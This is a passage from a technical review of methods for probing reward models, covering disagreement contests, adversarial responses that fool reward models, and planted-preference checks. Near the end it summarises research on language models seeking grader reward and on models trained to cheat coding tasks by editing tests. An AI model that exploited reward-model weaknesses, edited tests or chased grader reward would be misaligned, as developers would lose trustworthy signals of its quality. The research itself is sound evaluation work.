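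The last column is a better test, and it supports the verbosity label well. But these five components learned from the original HelpSteer ratings, which cover the same five qualities, so HelpSteer2 isn't a fully independent check. The result for complexity comes from only 35 pairs. A component that only counted words might also do well on the verbosity pairs. A researcher could test for this by comparing a long, informative answer with a shorter, repetitive one.

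The audit also found that simple classifiers could use ArmoRM's internal vector to predict, with 74–92% accuracy, whether each component's score was above its median. This is weak evidence that the components' labels are accurate, because each score is a weighted sum of that same vector and would be easy to decode whatever it measured.

Even an accurate label doesn't show how much a quality affects the final score, because the weights change with the prompt. Ignoring the verbosity penalty, a rise of 0.2 in the helpfulness component adds 0.06 to the final score if its weight is 0.3, but only 0.01 if its weight is 0.05. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for inspecting reward models, notes that for this reason any single direction for ArmoRM's score would be misleading. To find out what the whole model tracks, a researcher has to change the responses and measure the final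 margin.

### Conflicts that the experimenter chooses

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance which features to change or set against each other. This makes the results easy to interpret, and researchers can run the same test on many models. This approach suits a developer who already suspects a particular bias and wants to measure it.

However, most of these edits test one feature against no effect, rather than against a rival explanation. In the exercise example, length and jargon increased together:

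| First response | Second response | If length drives the score | If jargon drives the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and technical | Short and plain | Prefers the first | Prefers the first |
| Long and plain | Short and technical | Prefers the first | Prefers the second |

An experimenter who thinks of jargon can write the second pair by hand. A search for controversial inputs would look for such pairs automatically, but only if one of the surrogates included jargon.

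Fixed lists also leave out features that nobody suspected. An automated search found that one reward model favoured extra spaces between words, which weren't among the five features Bharadwaj and colleagues tested or the 15 Jiang and colleagues tested. The explainer that He and colleagues trained doesn't need a fixed list, but it is still limited to features that a language model names. They used the biases it found to build new training data for the reward model.

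## Setting reward models against each other

Disagreements between existing reward models can point to problems that nobody thought to put on a list of features. In January 2026, Luo and colleagues used such disagreements to rank reward models. Their method, Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition (PMDC), adapts MAD competition.

### How the competition works

The prompts came from six public test sets on subjects such as general knowledge, school mathematics and programming. Reward models might have seen these prompts in training, so the researchers used an automated method to rewrite them into more varied and difficult ones. They then drew 1,000 prompts and collected five responses to each from language models picked at random from a pool of 20. Ten reward models scored all 5,000 responses.

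PMDC puts each model's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula

s′ = (s − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are that model's lowest and highest scores on the whole set. Five responses form ten pairs, so there are 10,000 pairs to choose from. For any two reward models, the method keeps the k pairs with the largest difference in rescaled margin, |m_A − m_B|. Ten reward models make 45 contests, and with k = 10 the adjudicator judges only 450 pairs. The adjudicator, Claude Sonnet 4, had to name the better response without the option of a tie. Its instructions listed seven criteria, including accuracy, conciseness and depth. A reward model wins a pair if it agrees with the adjudicator and its rival doesn't. Luo and colleagues turned the wins into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to reward models instead of responses.

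| Reward model | Bradley-Terry score | Agreement with adjudicator | Score on *RewardBench 2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 2.488 | 91.6% | 75.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.271 | 74.8% | 76.7 |
| Reward-Model-Mistral-7B | 0.753 | 65.3% | – |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.065 | 49.9% | 73.9 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.000 | 48.3% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.185 | 44.1% | 73.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.455 | 37.6% | 78.4 |
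| Reward-Model-DeBERTa-v3-large | −0.507 | 36.7% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | −1.007 | 26.0% | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −1.059 | 24.9% | 84.1 |

The last column covers the seven models in that benchmark's published list of top performers. By the Bradley-Terry scores, the first model should win 97% of its disputes with the last. Luo and colleagues take the match between these scores and the agreement rates as a sign that the scores are reliable. But when every contest has the same number of pairs, Bradley-Terry scores always rank the models by number of wins, so the match isn't separate evidence.

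The order differs sharply from the one on *RewardBench 2*, where the model ranked last here comes first. The rank correlation for the seven models with both results is −0.32, although seven are too few to distinguish this from no relationship. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the same 8-billion-parameter model came first among open reward models on seven benchmarks. Luo and colleagues suggest that fixed benchmarks overestimate how well it handles unfamiliar cases.

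Another explanation is that the two tests measure different things. Most questions in *RewardBench 2* set one correct response against three flawed ones, while in PMDC both responses may be good. In one published example, both responses correctly explain that lemmings don't commit mass suicide, and the last-placed model lost because it preferred the less detailed one. In another, both responses pick the same correct answer to a multiple-choice question. The benchmark also has some outside support, since across 113 reward models its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how well the models selected responses in best-of-n sampling. Luo and colleagues did not compare their ranking with results of that kind.

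### Why the rates average 50 percent

When two reward models disagree about which item in a pair is better and the adjudicator has to choose, exactly one model agrees with the adjudicator. If this happens on every pair, the models' average agreement with the adjudicator must be 50%, however good or bad they are. The ten published agreement rates average 49.9%.

They also appear to come from a larger run than the one with 450 pairs. With k = 10, each model takes part in 90 pairs, and no whole number out of 90 gives 74.8%. All ten rates are possible with 900 pairs each, which would mean k = 100 and 4,500 pairs in total. In that case the models agreed with the adjudicator 4,492 times altogether, and opposite sides on every pair would have produced 4,500. The selection formula doesn't require opposite preferences, but the models probably had them on nearly every pair. (The alternative is that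 pairs on which both models were right almost exactly balanced pairs on which both were wrong.)

A rate of 24.9% is therefore not an estimate of accuracy on ordinary responses. To compare two models' accuracy on ordinary pairs, we would also need to know how often they disagree. Suppose the selected pairs are typical of the models' disagreements. If model A is right on 90% of the pairs where it disagrees with model B, but they disagree on only 2% of ordinary pairs, A is more accurate by 0.02 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 1.6 percentage points. If model C is right on only 60% of the pairs where it disagrees with model D, but they disagree on 30% of ordinary pairs, C is more accurate by 6 points. PMDC gives every contest the same number of pairs, so its ranking can't distinguish rare disagreements from common ones. The rates also depend on which models are included, since adding three weak models would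 raise the other models' rates.

The ranking is repeatable. Most reward models held the same or neighbouring places across five runs with newly sampled prompts and language models, while randomly chosen pairs gave much less stable rankings. Even k = 5 gave nearly the same order as k = 100. This rules out luck as the main explanation, but a systematic bias in the method would also produce a repeatable ranking.

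### How one outlier can tilt a contest

The models' scores need some rescaling. When Christian and colleagues scored one-word answers to a single prompt, the variance of the scores was about 12 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and below 0.001 for ArmoRM. With raw scores, Skywork's margins alone would determine which inputs were selected.

But min-max rescaling depends only on a model's highest and lowest scores. Suppose reward models X and Y both score ordinary responses from 0 to 10, and X also scores one garbled response at −90. X's range is now 100, so the rescaling divides X's margins by 100 and Y's by only 10.

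| X's raw margin | Y's raw margin | Discrepancy without the outlier | Discrepancy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| +9 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| +5 | −5 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| +1 | −9 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| +9 | +8 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Without the outlier, the first three pairs are equally good choices. With it, the method first selects the pair on which Y is most confident and X has almost no preference, then a pair on which both models prefer the same response. The comparison now mostly tests Y's extreme judgments, which hurts Y if they include its worst errors and helps Y if they are usually right.

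A garbled response can widen a reward model's range, but so can the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, because the range covers all 1,000 prompts. If these constants vary widely between prompts, the range will be wide and the model's rescaled margins will be small.

A Skywork V2 model lost in all five examples that Luo and colleagues published, and in four of them it had the larger rescaled margin. The V2 margin was 0.43 against the rival's 0.19 on two poems for Women's Day, and 0.53 against 0.07 on the multiple-choice question. We would expect this pattern if rescaling had compressed the rivals' margins, but also if the V2 models were confident and wrong, and the researchers chose these examples to illustrate failures. Normalisation is therefore a possible source of bias, but nobody has shown that it affected the ranking. A simple check would be to repeat the selection with each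 model's margins divided by their standard deviation.

### What the adjudicator favours

Luo and colleagues checked the adjudicator, Claude, on 200 of the selected pairs. It agreed with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 95.0% of them, with GLM-4-Plus on 96.0%, and with the majority vote of three language-technology researchers on 94.5%.

Agreement between language models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs with known answers. The three judges averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula for correlated pairs given earlier, they were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. Wrong reference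 labels could explain part of the correlation, since accurate judges would all appear to err on a mislabelled pair. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, but couldn't determine the cause.

The human check is therefore more important, and its result is good, since errors on 5.5% of pairs are unlikely to explain a gap between 91.6% and 24.9%. However, three researchers in one field may share Claude's taste for thorough, well-organised answers, while other users may not.

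A reward model could win a contest because it shares the adjudicator's taste. For example, one response in each disputed pair might be more accurate and the other more detailed, with reward model A always preferring the accurate one and B the detailed one. If the adjudicator chooses the detailed response 60% of the time, B beats A by 60 to 40, even though A tracks the feature that most developers would want.

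Judges that assess language models' answers show effects like this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same family, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges give higher scores to models whose answers resemble their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Nobody seems to have measured the same effect for judges that decide between reward models.

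### Models that the contest did not target

Earlier work on language models suggests that a set of disputed pairs with verdicts could be an unfair benchmark for other reward models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) started with four standard test sets and 18 language models. Each model in turn served as the adversary. A filtering algorithm trained simple classifiers on the adversary's internal vectors, removed the questions that most of the classifiers answered correctly, and repeated this until few easy questions remained. The researchers then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

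Stronger adversaries made the questions harder for nearly every model. On one test set, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest adversary none scored above 45%. Models typically fell several places in the ranking when the filter used their own pretrained network, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed from one adversary to the next. Human annotators agreed less on the questions that survived filtering. PMDC may have avoided this problem, since its human majority and its language-model judges agreed on more than 92% of the disputed pairs.

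PMDC is also more balanced, because each contest targets both of its reward models equally. It would become unfair if an eleventh model were scored on the existing pairs. Suppose all ten original models agree with the adjudicator on 80% of ordinary pairs. They average 50% on their disputed pairs, because only one of the two models in a contest can match each verdict. An equally accurate newcomer whose errors are unrelated to theirs would still score about 80%, enough for second place in the published table. A newcomer built on the same pretrained network as one of the ten would probably score closer to that model. A fair comparison requires new contests between the newcomer and each of the ten, which takes 100 more verdicts with k = 10.

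### Every possible one-word answer

PMDC can find disagreements only among the responses in its pool. The one-word comparison by Christian and colleagues didn't have this limit because it covered each model's whole vocabulary, which is about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

When scoring answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, a reward model built on Gemma scored words such as "love" and "wonder" highest, while one that the same developer built on Llama scored "freedom" and "opportunity" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

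To compare the models with people, the researchers used a website where visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs drawn from more than 7,000 things, people and ideas. On average, two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order (a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, of 0.55), while a reward model and the website's visitors agreed on about 64% (τ of 0.29).

The reward models therefore resembled each other more than they resembled the visitors. Some of that difference is noise in the human ranking, and the visitors weren't a representative sample. But most of the models shared some large departures from the human ranking. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average, perhaps because identity terms appear so often in the rejected responses of safety training data. Setting two reward models against each other is unlikely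 to reveal a bias like this if they share it.

Pretraining seems to explain part of the variation between models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored words from standard psychological lists as answers to 54 prompts. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. The original language models differed in the same way. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical preference data, changing only the starting language model.

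Luo and colleagues suggest that size and architecture explain why two Gemma models came first. Those two are the only Gemma models in the competition and the only models with 27 billion parameters, so the ranking can't separate the effect of size from the effect of what Gemma learned in pretraining.

### Responses that one model likes and another rejects

Longer responses rule out an exhaustive search, but a language model can learn to write the disputed ones. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to find responses that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. With both models' scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the policy's reward is

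r₁(y) − λ · r₂(y), provided that r₁(y) is above the target's average for ordinary responses to the prompt.

A response that misses this threshold earns a much lower reward. The weight λ on the second model's score was between 8 and 12, to favor responses that this model scores negatively. For example, one response might get +4 from the target and +1 from the second model, and another +1 and −2. The target's score is 3 points higher in both cases, but the first response may well be good, since both models score it positively. With λ = 10, the rewards become −6 and +21, so the policy learns to write responses of the second kind. In a simulation where a separate reward model supplied the correct scores, 93% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 16% when the two models had equal weights.

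The researchers then attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the target scored the new response above an ordinary one but the adjudicator preferred the ordinary one.

| Target | Adjudicator: people | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

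Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to text without punctuation. Responses that exploited one model's weakness had little or no effect on the others.

The Skywork model later won PMDC. PMDC used ordinary responses from language models, while these attacks used responses optimised against the target, so the two results are compatible. But winning PMDC evidently doesn't mean that a model is hard for a policy to exploit.

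The 24% in the table may be low because Llama 405B shares a blind spot with the 70B reward model, which comes from the same family. Bukharin and colleagues note that the attacks may fool language-model judges in general. A stricter rule could also explain part of the gap between Llama 405B and people, because the language models had to prefer the ordinary response in both presentation orders. But DeepSeek-R1's figure was 71% under the same rule.

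Using a second reward model in place of the right answer has limits. In the simulation, disagreement between two reward models correlated with quality at −0.70 for the optimised responses, but only −0.05 for ordinary ones. A small disagreement is therefore almost no help in identifying bad responses. The method also misses any bad response that both reward models score highly.

### Training on the disputed responses

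Disputed responses might also help to repair reward models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model similar to ArmoRM on 4,500 disputed pairs, using the adjudicator's verdicts as labels. Its scores on *RewardBench 2* rose by 4.5 points for mathematics and 7.1 for questions with several right answers, but fell by 5.4 points for staying on topic and 1.6 for safety.

They report that the overall score rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. But that score is the plain average of the benchmark's six parts, and the six published results after fine-tuning average 58.0%, a gain of only 1.2 points. If each part is weighted by its number of prompts, the score falls slightly, from 60.8% to 60.2%. The researchers also didn't fine-tune the model on 4,500 randomly chosen pairs for comparison, so it's unclear whether selecting disputed pairs helped.

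Bukharin and colleagues had better results with fewer examples. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original training data, each with an ordinary response marked as preferred and an optimised response marked as rejected. No adjudicator labelled these pairs. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. Accuracy on the original RewardBench hardly changed (83.3% before and 84.0% after), so an ordinary benchmark would have missed most of the benefit. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the optimised responses were too similar to each other. The procedure took about three times as much computing as standard RLHF.

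Training on disputed examples can make a model worse if the labels come from the model that is wrong about them. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that train on their own judgments of their answers. When the researchers concentrated the training on questions where those judgments differed most from GPT-5's, one small model's share of good answers fell from 88.6% to 39.9% in three rounds.

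### What a ranking leaves unsaid about features

A ranking doesn't explain the models' choices, and features that two models share are especially hard to see because they cancel in the selection formula. Suppose one model's margin is the difference in correctness plus the difference in length, and the other's is the difference in politeness plus the difference in length. Subtracting the second margin from the first leaves only the difference in correctness minus the difference in politeness. If all ten models rewarded padding equally, the competition would never select a pair for that reason.

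Features that do differ between models are easier to find, but the disputed pairs don't isolate them. Luo and colleagues conclude from their examples that some models have a bias towards short answers. In the lemming example, the adjudicator's preferred response gives more detail about the myth's origins, but it also opens by calling the user's question "fantastic". The preferred response to a question about glowing metals also praises the question at the start, and its rival doesn't. The Skywork V2 models may have scored these responses lower because of their detail, their praise or something else, and the adjudicator may have preferred them for any of the same reasons.

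The disputed pairs are still a good place to look for hypotheses. A researcher could calculate the difference between two reward models' margins on each pair and fit a surrogate to that difference. A large weight on praise would suggest that the models treat praise differently. To test this, the researcher could replace the opening compliment in the lemming answer with a neutral sentence of the same length and score both versions with each model.

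## When every candidate hypothesis is wrong

A search for controversial inputs can only help choose between hypotheses that somebody has written down. It works well when one of them is correct. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) describes a noiseless simulation in which one of eight candidate causal structures linking four variables was correct. Choosing each intervention to maximise disagreement between the remaining candidates identified the correct structure in 1.50 rounds on average, compared with 2.24 for random interventions. But nobody has a complete list of the features that a real reward model responds to, so the correct hypothesis may be missing.

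The odds from a statistical comparison don't show whether every candidate hypothesis is wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is assumed to be either 0.2 or 0.8, when it is neither. If the coin is fair, both candidates are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four, so 52 heads in 100 tosses give odds of 256 to 1. In 100 tosses, the odds will favour one of the candidates at least this strongly 76% of the time, and the next 100 tosses may favour the other just as strongly.

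Bayesian model comparison can be overconfident in practice when every candidate model is wrong. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) gives this explanation for implausibly confident conclusions about evolutionary trees, and *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) notes that a moderate change in the data can shift nearly all the probability to a different model.

### A decisive win for a false hypothesis

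Suppose a reward model scores responses only on confident tone, subtracting 1 point for each hedging phrase, such as "I think" or "perhaps". (Fein and colleagues found that real reward models penalise hedging.) A researcher who hasn't considered tone compares two other hypotheses. The length surrogate predicts 1 point for every 100 extra words, and the politeness surrogate predicts 1 point for every extra polite phrase. Both fit ordinary responses fairly well, because longer ordinary responses also tend to be more polite and more confident.

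The search then looks for pairs in which one answer is 200 words longer and the other has two more polite phrases. The surrogates' predictions differ by 4 points on every such pair, whatever the tone.

| Hedging in the longer, less polite answer | Length surrogate | Politeness surrogate | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fewer phrases | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Equally many | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Two more phrases | +2 | −2 | −2 |

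A language model that writes the polite answers will probably soften them with phrases such as "you might perhaps like to", so nearly all the pairs will be like those in the top row. The length surrogate predicts these perfectly. If both surrogates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, a single pair favours length by about 3,000 to 1, although the reward model ignores length. More pairs from the same language model would favour length again. If the model had put the hedges in the longer answers instead, the same odds would have favoured politeness.

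### Why searching for disagreement makes this worse

The search can also exploit errors in how a feature is measured. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* counts line breaks, which is a reasonable measure of paragraphing for most responses. But a search for pairs with very different counts might return a list with a blank line after every item, where the line breaks separate items rather than paragraphs.

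Such errors can make a true hypothesis lose. Suppose a reward model really does give 1 point for each correct point in an answer. Software counts the words exactly, but a language model counts the correct points and sometimes gets them wrong. Length and completeness are closely confounded in the pool, so the real disagreement between the two hypotheses has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, while the miscounting adds an error with a standard deviation of 1. If both are normally distributed and independent, the error makes up on average

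1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 80%

of any measured disagreement. In a pair selected for an apparent disagreement of 4 points, about 3.2 points are error and 0.8 are real. The reward model responds to the correct points that are actually there, so the completeness surrogate misses its margin by about 3.2 points and the length surrogate by only 0.8, and length wins.

If the real disagreement had a standard deviation of 2 points, error would make up only 20% of the measured disagreement, and the comparison would favor completeness. The problem is therefore worst when the hypotheses are closely confounded, which is also when researchers most need controversial inputs. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the features of the selected pairs again with an independent method. In the example, a second count with unrelated errors would show an average disagreement of about 0.8 points instead of 4. This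 takes little work, because only the selected pairs need a second count.

Even with perfect measurements, inputs that are informative under a wrong model can be misleading. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, studied this problem for experiments chosen by expected information gain. One of their simulations fits a straight line to data from the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x². If x runs from 0 to 4, the most informative points for fitting a line are the two ends, where the curve equals 1. A line fitted to perfect measurements there is flat at 1 and misses the peak of 3 in the middle. Its mean squared error over the whole range is 2.13, compared with 0.36 for the best possible straight line, and more measurements at the ends would not reduce this error.

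Tang and colleagues found that choosing inputs that were representative as well as informative gave better predictions in this simulation. Adding a third criterion, which favours inputs where the error from fitting is likely to offset the error from using the wrong kind of model, improved predictions further. This combined method also predicted best in their other two simulations, even though its inputs were the least representative, so making inputs more representative is not a complete solution. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, looking for the experiment with the best worst case.

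*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) reports that models which allow for more noise suffer less from this kind of bias. Surrogates can also allow for more error. If the assumed error is raised from 1 point to 3, the pair above favours length by about 2.4 to 1 instead of 3,000 to 1. But ten such pairs, treated as independent, would still favour length by about 7,000 to 1, so raising the assumed error only delays the mistake.

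### What the candidates can leave out

In the example, the candidate hypotheses all leave out confident tone. Leaving out a feature can also make an otherwise correct hypothesis predict worse than a crude one. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, simulated a young zebrafish with a known brain circuit. When they removed the visual input from the true circuit, it predicted neural activity less accurately than a simple baseline that assumed activity would stay the same. When they restored the input, the circuit's error fell almost to zero.

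Sometimes the candidate hypotheses include the right features but omit an interaction between them. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point per 100 extra words for open questions, such as why Rome fell, and nothing for closed ones, such as the capital of Peru. A length surrogate fitted to an equal mix of the two gives 0.5 points per 100 words. For 200 extra words, it predicts a margin of +1 on both types, while the actual margins are +2 for open questions and 0 for closed ones. These errors average zero across the mix, so the researcher has to look at each type of question separately to notice them.

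The search can hide this interaction. It is easy to write a long answer to a closed question without adding any correct points, so a search for pairs that separate length from completeness may return mostly closed questions. The length hypothesis would then lose the comparison, even though length strongly affects the reward for open questions.

No input can separate some other hypotheses. Suppose a question has five correct points. One hypothesis is that the score rises by 1 for each point an answer includes, and another is that it falls by 1 for each point an answer leaves out. An answer with three points scores 3 under the first and −2 under the second. The two scores differ by 5 for every answer to this question, and adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores has no practical consequence.

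Two hypotheses about the network's internal calculations can also predict identical scores. The difference between them could matter later, because further training might change the two mechanisms differently. A researcher has to look inside the network to decide between them, and can still get the wrong answer. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested methods that neuroscientists use to compare models with brain recordings. They replaced the recordings with noise-free activations from known networks, and included the correct architecture among the candidates. One popular method, linear regression, identified most layers correctly, but it matched some layers of ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, to a network that has them. Another method, centered kernel alignment, ranked the correct architecture first for every network they tested, though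 sometimes by a small margin.

A failed search for controversial inputs doesn't prove that two hypotheses are equivalent. They may differ only on inputs that the search never reached.

### Checking the winner

One check is to compare the winning hypothesis's error with the best achievable error as well as with its rivals' errors. For a reward model, a complete explanation would predict the margins almost perfectly. If the three kinds of pair in the confidence example were equally common, the length surrogate would have a mean squared error of 6.67. Predicting a margin of 0 for every pair would give 2.67, so the surrogate is worse than having no hypothesis. But this check needs a varied set of pairs. If the longer answer always has two fewer hedging phrases, the length surrogate makes no errors and passes the check.

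Good predictions can also come from poor explanations. For one reward model, the best explanations that He and colleagues produced predicted which response it preferred 91.6% of the time, although fewer than half of them passed the two-way editing test described earlier. The prediction test was fairly easy because the explainer knew which response had scored higher and only had to name a difference that pointed to that response.

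A flexible baseline can help to show what is missing. The researcher trains a flexible model, such as a neural network, to predict the margins from the same named features, and another to predict them from the full text. These made-up figures show the share of variation in the margins that each would explain on new pairs:

| What the surrogate lacks | Surrogate with fixed weights | Flexible model, same features | Flexible model, full text |
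|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing important | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| An interaction | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| A feature | 60% | 60% | 95% |

If nobody recorded whether each question was open or closed, the interaction with length would look like a missing feature. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) describes making the model more flexible as a natural response to misspecification.

A flexible model can learn the wrong thing too. In the zebrafish simulation, Lueckmann and colleagues had a language model write and improve programs that predicted neural activity. The best program beat every standard forecasting method on familiar patterns of visual motion, but programs found this way failed on a new pattern and got the connections between neurons wrong. Information about which neurons were connected largely fixed both problems. For reward models, it's therefore important to test the baseline on pairs that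 combine features in unfamiliar ways.

Researchers can also look for pairs on which every candidate fails. If m(q) is the reward model's margin for pair q and m_i(q) is candidate i's prediction, the search maximises

min |m(q) − m_i(q)|, with the minimum taken over the candidates.

In the confidence example, this value is 2 for pairs with equal hedging and 0 for the others, because one of the two surrogates happens to be right about each of the others. The search would return the equal-hedging pairs, where neither length nor politeness explains the score. A mixture of the two could explain a margin of 0 on these pairs, but it would also predict 0 for the others. The results can suggest new hypotheses, but the researcher needs fresh pairs to test them because the search used the reward model's own margins to choose these.

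Such a search may soon stop producing better hypotheses. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) compared ways of choosing examples for an AI system that proposes hypotheses. When the system was given mainly cases that its current hypotheses predicted badly, accuracy rose quickly but levelled off after 10 to 15 rounds. Accuracy kept improving with random cases, so it seems sensible to include some random pairs too.

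The most direct way to check a winning hypothesis is to change only the feature it names. In the confidence example, adding 200 words without changing the hedging or politeness would leave the score unchanged, which would refute the length hypothesis. Real edits may change other features too, but other reward models can serve as a control. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested whether a reward model preferred the keyword "AI" by comparing responses with and without it for 1,000 prompts. Responses with the keyword averaged 5.84 and those without it averaged 5.23, and the keyword version won 76.9% of the pairs. Four other reward models gave the keyword versions lower average scores, so those responses probably weren't just better written. However, a response that mentions AI may also discuss it, so the test can't distinguish a preference for the word from a preference for the topic.

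### Planting a known answer

A researcher can test these checks on a reward model with a known preference. Adding a bonus for a chosen feature to an existing model's score creates a preference that is known exactly but is simple. Training a reward model to prefer the feature is more realistic, but the model may instead learn to prefer something that correlates with it. For example, if the feature is confidence and the confident answers in the training data are also shorter, the model may learn to prefer short answers. The researcher should therefore use separate edits to confirm the planted preference before testing the checks.

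The whole procedure is worth running twice on such a model, once with the planted feature among the candidates and once without it. On the second run, the procedure should reject every candidate as inadequate. Model recovery simulations often leave out this second run. When Golan and colleagues simulated their face experiment, one of the six candidate networks always generated the judgments, so the simulations couldn't show what would happen if all six were wrong. A planted effect can also be zero, as when Reber and colleagues tested whether a review's first letter affects its score.

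A method that recovers one planted answer may not recover another. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an AI auditing agent on language models with planted biases about race, gender or age in medical questions. The agent recovered the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Extra tools didn't always help. On one model with an age bias, the agent scored 3.00 to 3.33 out of 5 when it could only read the model's answers, but 1.00 every time when it could also steer the model.

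*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI published in July 2026, includes a measure that looked reasonable but failed on planted answers. The researchers wanted to know whether language models do what their users and developers want, or whatever earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs in training. The two hypotheses predict the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what users and developers want.

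The researchers' original measure changed a model's beliefs about one authority at a time. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents about a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and another copy on documents about a grader that prefers ordinary loops. If the two copies wrote different code, that suggested the model was trying to please the grader. They repeated this with documents about users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law.

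To test the measure, researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The measure should have found the largest shift when the documents described a version's own target, but the shift was about the same whichever authority the documents described. The models' written reasoning suggested why. After training on documents about a fictional EU regulation that favoured list comprehensions, the version that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership concluded that the leadership would want to comply, so it used list comprehensions. The documents had changed its beliefs about what both the EU and the leadership wanted, so the hypotheses that it aimed to please one or the other no longer predicted different code.

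A model whose only goal is to help users might also shift towards the grader's supposed preference, because it could infer that users like what the grader rewards. Without the specially trained models, the researchers could easily have taken such a shift as evidence of reward-seeking.

The researchers then wrote two sets of documents that gave two authorities opposite preferences, with the preferences swapped between the sets. On short Python tasks, the resulting difference in behavior identified the right target for all three versions. For example, the version trained to please the grader used list comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than when the preferences were reversed.

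On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to the training rather than the measure. The original model already favoured the grader, and this version had shifted towards users by comparison. Separate checks also showed that it had learned its target least well. Their explanation is plausible, but when a planted preference is weak, it's hard to tell whether the training or the measure failed.

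A test on models the researchers had not trained also supports the measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On the short Python tasks, one model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without this training. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 without the training.

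The contrastive measure still compares only the authorities on the researchers' list. The researchers acknowledge that something not on the list, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, might influence a model more than the grader does. The specially trained models couldn't reveal such an influence, because all three of their targets came from the same list.

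## When the inputs are unlike real responses

A hypothesis can pass all of these checks and still be true only of the inputs in the test. Controversial inputs are often unusual, because ordinary ones failed to distinguish between the hypotheses. Critics can therefore object that optimised inputs only expose quirks in how a reward model scores unusual responses, and that these quirks don't affect its scores for ordinary ones.

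The objection makes three assumptions. The first is that a reward model scores unusual text by different rules, and there is fairly good evidence that it can. The second is that a search for disagreement will find such text, which depends on what guides the search. The third is that failures on such text have no practical consequences, but they often do.

### Do results carry over to ordinary inputs?

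In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) tested whether findings from optimised inputs apply to ordinary ones. They used recordings from the visual cortex of three macaques that had seen both objects on natural backgrounds and abstract patterns optimised by a computer. For each recording site, they fitted a regression to predict the response from the activations of ResNet50, an image network.

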